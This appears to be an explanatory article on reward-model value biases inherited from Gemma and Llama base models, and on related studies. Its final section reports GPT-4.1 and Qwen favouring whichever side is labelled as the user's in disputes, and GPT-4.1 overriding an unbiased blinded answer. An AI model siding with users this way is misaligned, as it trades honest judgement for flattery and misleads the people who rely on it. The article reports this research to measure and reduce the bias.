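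A chatbot that learned to avoid naming groups in history lessons or medical advice, where those names belong, would serve some people worse than others. A low score is reasonable when the question asks for the greatest or worst thing ever, because any group would be a strange answer. The study could not determine whether harmlessness training causes the avoidance, because developers seldom document their training data well enough to check.

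Other researchers have found social biases with different tests. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of demographic groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and instructing them to adopt a group's point of view did not fully correct this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers 27 reward models. Leading models favoured text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but they favoured text that confirmed stereotypes about gender and profession, so an average over all four could look neutral. The direction of bias also varied between models, which fits the disagreement Christian and his colleagues found.

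### Searching for longer answers

To partly address the objection about one-word answers, the researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method others had invented to find text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The search starts from a filler string such as "x x x". It calculates which replacement tokens are likely to raise the reward model's score, tries some of them, keeps an improvement and repeats. The method can also search for the lowest score. It works on answers far too long for an exhaustive search, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best or worst one.

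The researchers report that the small Gemma-based model gave a very high score for "the best thing ever" to a string that praised "authentic Love" in broken grammar and ended with "Cheers friend!" For "the worst thing ever", the highest-scoring strings were mostly evasive answers that called the question subjective or impossible to measure. Strings of meaningless code scored lowest on both prompts, and "Jews" again appeared among the low-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst".

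Formatting greatly affected scores. The word "LOVE" scored 4.56 by itself and 9.05 with the asterisks that chatbots use for bold type. By the Bradley–Terry rule, that gap means people would choose the version with asterisks about 99 times out of 100. So longer answers don't remove the oddities of the one-word test, and they add new ones. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with human rankings or the formal tests of framing on longer answers.

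It also remains unclear how much any of this affects a finished chatbot. During RLHF, developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from the text it would have written before this training. A bizarre string can therefore score very highly but have almost no influence, because the model would hardly ever write it. A small preference between two ordinary words could matter more, since training would apply it again and again. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bonus for common words may contribute to chatbots' bland prose, but they did not train a chatbot on any of the ten models to test this. They also could not say why one model favoured "love" and another "freedom", because the models differed in several ways at once, including size and base model.

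## What reward models inherit from pretraining

The reward model that ranked "LOVE" first and the one that ranked "freedom" first had more similar training than most pairs among the ten. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences, but had started one from Gemma and the other from Llama. If those preferences alone determined the scores, the two models should have ranked much the same words at the top. Because they didn't, the base model was the most likely cause of the difference.

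The 2025 data only modestly supported this suspicion. Base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly pairs of reward models ranked tokens. When Christian and colleagues put base model and leaderboard position into one regression, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05. But the two factors were hard to separate with only ten models, because the top three on the leaderboard all used Gemma and the next six all used Llama.

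In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) retested the same ten reward models with better questions. They then looked for the difference in the underlying language models, and finally trained their own reward models.

### Agency and communion

Psychologists often sort values along two broad dimensions, which David Bakan named agency and communion in 1966. Agency concerns a person's own goals and covers words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion concerns relationships with others and covers "love", "family" and "friendship". Experts have compiled word lists for both, building on research into recommendation letters, which tend to describe women in more communal and less agentic terms than men.

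The researchers had the ten reward models score words from these lists as answers to 54 questions. They made half of the questions by combining one of three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good") with one of three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and one of three ways of asking for a single word. They made the other half the same way, but asked for the worst thing.

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, was 0.40 to 0.43 for these differences. At 0.4 the groups overlap a great deal. If both follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

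The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models is relative, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The negative questions tested whether a model might give "success" a high score whatever the question, just as some names of groups had scored badly as both the greatest and the worst thing. Here the rankings did depend on the question. On the "worst" questions the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based ones did. The reversal was less consistent for a second word list, which covered five moral themes. Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity, but only the difference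 for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity may therefore reflect how the models score certain words in general more than they reflect values.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

If the split comes from the base models, it should exist before any reward training. The researchers measured the probability that small versions of Gemma and Llama gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as the next word. They found the same split in the versions that Google and Meta had trained to follow instructions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

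They also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for differences. For this they used a result from the mathematics of RLHF. With the usual penalty for straying from the model's original text, the ideal outcome of the training has a known form:

P(answer | tuned model) ∝ P(answer | base model) × exp(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a base model gives "love" and "freedom" a probability of 50% each, β is 1, and the reward for "freedom" is one point higher. Training then multiplies the odds of "freedom" by e, or about 2.72, which raises its probability to 73%.

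The calculation also works backwards, so both sets of probabilities together give the reward, apart from its scale and a constant shared by every answer to the question. The log of 0.73/0.5 is 0.38 and the log of 0.27/0.5 is −0.62, and the difference between them is the one-point gap in reward. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this link in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train a language model on human choices without a separate reward model.

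Christian and colleagues calculated which reward would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though Llama was not made by training Gemma. They then ranked every token by that reward.

Rare tokens spoil this ranking. Let p be the probability that the first model gives a token and q the probability that the second gives it. A word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 has a log-ratio of 1.1. A scrap of computer code with p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻⁶ has a log-ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it as an answer. A vocabulary holds a great many such scraps, and they can crowd out the words that matter. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

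score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The word now scores ½ × 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.44, and the scrap of code scores 0.0000035.

To test the formula, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and compared it with the original. On questions left out of the training, the formula ranked all ten words highest. One of the seven alternatives they tried did equally well, but they preferred this formula because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

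They then compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model on the "greatest thing ever" question. Of the 85,517 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above the asterisks used for bold type. "That" came second and "Friend" sixth on Llama's side, so the list did not divide cleanly between agency and communion. But when the researchers paired three sizes of Gemma with seven Llama models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. The pairings reuse the same few models, so they are not 21 independent tests, but they make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one small model.

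### Training on identical choices

Existing reward models differ in their data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones under identical settings. Half started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and half from a Llama model with 3 billion. The researchers trained each model with the Bradley–Terry rule on one of two collections of human and automated preferences. They used either all 77,000 comparisons in Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the larger Unified Feedback. After every thousand training steps, they saved a copy of the model and used it to score its whole vocabulary.

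Training on the same Skywork data narrowed the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models but did not close it. The gap was widest at the start, shrank over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 steps, and then levelled off. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose in the ranking while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "marriages" and "families" rose and "accuracy" fell.

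The amount of data mattered more than its source. Mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 comparisons. In a smaller, exploratory experiment with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, the Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and a gap remained after 100,000 comparisons.

The researchers also examined Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that Rui Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The two groups of models still differed strikingly. But Yang's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it may also preserve the base model's biases. Yang's group had also made the "LOVE" and "freedom" models, so this unusual method may partly explain the contrast that prompted the study.

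One plausible reason the gap would stop narrowing is that most comparisons have little to do with love or freedom. A person who picks the clearer explanation of a tax form doesn't show whether love or freedom matters more. This is a new form of Ng and Russell's old problem, that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Where people's choices don't determine a score, training is unlikely to change what the base model supplied.

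Research on language models fits this explanation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. Fine-tuning largely set the models' positions on topics such as immigration. In one Llama model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer on that topic by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Standard preference data usually changed the positions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Preference training could change the models' positions when the researchers wrote pairs of answers with clearly opposed values.

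A developer who wants to remove an inherited bias may therefore need comparisons that directly target it, and perhaps far fewer than 100,000. Christian and colleagues varied the source and number of comparisons but did not test comparisons that target a specific bias.

### Choosing a base model

Christian and colleagues conclude that for open-source developers, the choice of base model is as much about values as about performance. They have good evidence that the base model affects a reward model's scores, even when the human choices used in training are identical. The claim that values matter as much as performance is harder to justify because, as in their 2025 work, they did not train a chatbot on any of the reward models. A chatbot could inherit the same bias from both the reward model and its own base model, since the RLHF penalty keeps it close to the base model. Nobody has measured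 how large the combined effect would be.

The experiments were also narrow. They covered three model families, one of them only briefly, and the reward models that the researchers trained were tiny by commercial standards. To save computation, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might have removed more of the bias. All the results come from very short answers, though the 54 phrasings rule out the possibility that they depend on one particular wording.

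The word "pretraining" in the title is also a difficulty, because the new reward models started from versions of Gemma and Llama that had already been through their makers' post-training, which could have added to the split. The split also appears in the earlier versions, which shows that it begins in pretraining but not how much of it comes from there. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, ranked 265 values at each stage in the training of Olmo 3, a model whose developers have released all their data. The largest changes came after pretraining, during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. This does not contradict Christian's result, because the study followed a single model, and two model families can both change a great deal in post-training while remaining as far apart as before.

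Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training can remove a bias. They gave eleven copies of a Llama model different political leanings by training them on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' usual answers to survey questions. Another round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mixture, brought all eleven back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation on an even mixture changed their leanings little. Training on examples can therefore remove a bias that survives training on comparisons. This is more useful for building chatbots than for building reward models, which normally learn from comparisons alone.

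Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the best independent support in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked models questions such as what a person would say to a friend whose cake deserved one star, and inferred from the answers how much weight the models gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama models in eight set-ups, using two collections of feedback and two training methods. The feedback shifted the weights, mostly in the first quarter of training, but the Qwen and Llama models did not converge on the same weights.

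However, Murthy's results seem to conflict with Christian's. Murthy's Qwen models generally gave less weight to kindness than the Llama models did, whereas Christian's Qwen-based reward model ranked communion words higher than the Llama-based one. Both results can be right, because the models and tasks were different. But a high score for "love" may be a poor guide to how kindly a chatbot would answer.

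### Predicting people and ignoring the user

Christian also co-wrote two 2026 papers on finished language models. One of them, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), has dozens of co-authors and returns to his complaint that computer scientists lacked a real model of human decision making. The researchers assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people had to decide whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were real English words. The researchers measured the probability each language model assigned to the response the person gave.

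Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Post-training lowered performance by an average of d = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The post-trained models' single best guess was also right less often than the base models', so the gap is not simply a result of post-trained models being too confident to match people's erratic choices.

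A less human-like model is not necessarily worse. The loss was largest in language experiments and in reasoning, where people make mistakes that an assistant should not copy. But researchers increasingly use chatbots as stand-ins for human participants, and a base model is usually better for that purpose. Post-training can also make a model more human-like if that is its goal. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on human responses from such experiments, predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on new tasks (d = 0.28).

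In the other paper, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked whether a model can disregard something it has been told. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes, and always included both sides in full. They changed only the order and the labels, so that each side was sometimes "my side" and sometimes "their side". They tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model.

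GPT-4.1 and Qwen both strongly favoured the user's side. Labelling a position as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's support for it by an average of 9.34 logits, a logarithmic measure of odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 11,000. For Qwen the shift was 16.10 logits. Qwen remained strongly biased whatever instructions the researchers gave it. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed its bias instead of removing it, and it then favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

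To reduce this bias, Christian and Mazor showed the model how a fresh copy of itself had answered the same question with the labels changed to "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen followed the blinded copy in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, and the bias towards the user became much smaller. The researchers also tested the method on 520 prompts about decisions such as loans and promotions, varying a person's race and gender. Neither model significantly favoured any group when it could see the blinded answer. However, when the models could choose whether to consult a copy about the disputes, they seldom did, and when they did, they often left out necessary information.

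GPT-4.1 still showed some bias towards the user when the researchers supplied the blinded answer. It accepted that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor call this "knowingly" sycophantic because the model had an unbiased answer and overrode it. But the model making the final decision could still see which side was the user's, so the original bias may have influenced that decision too.
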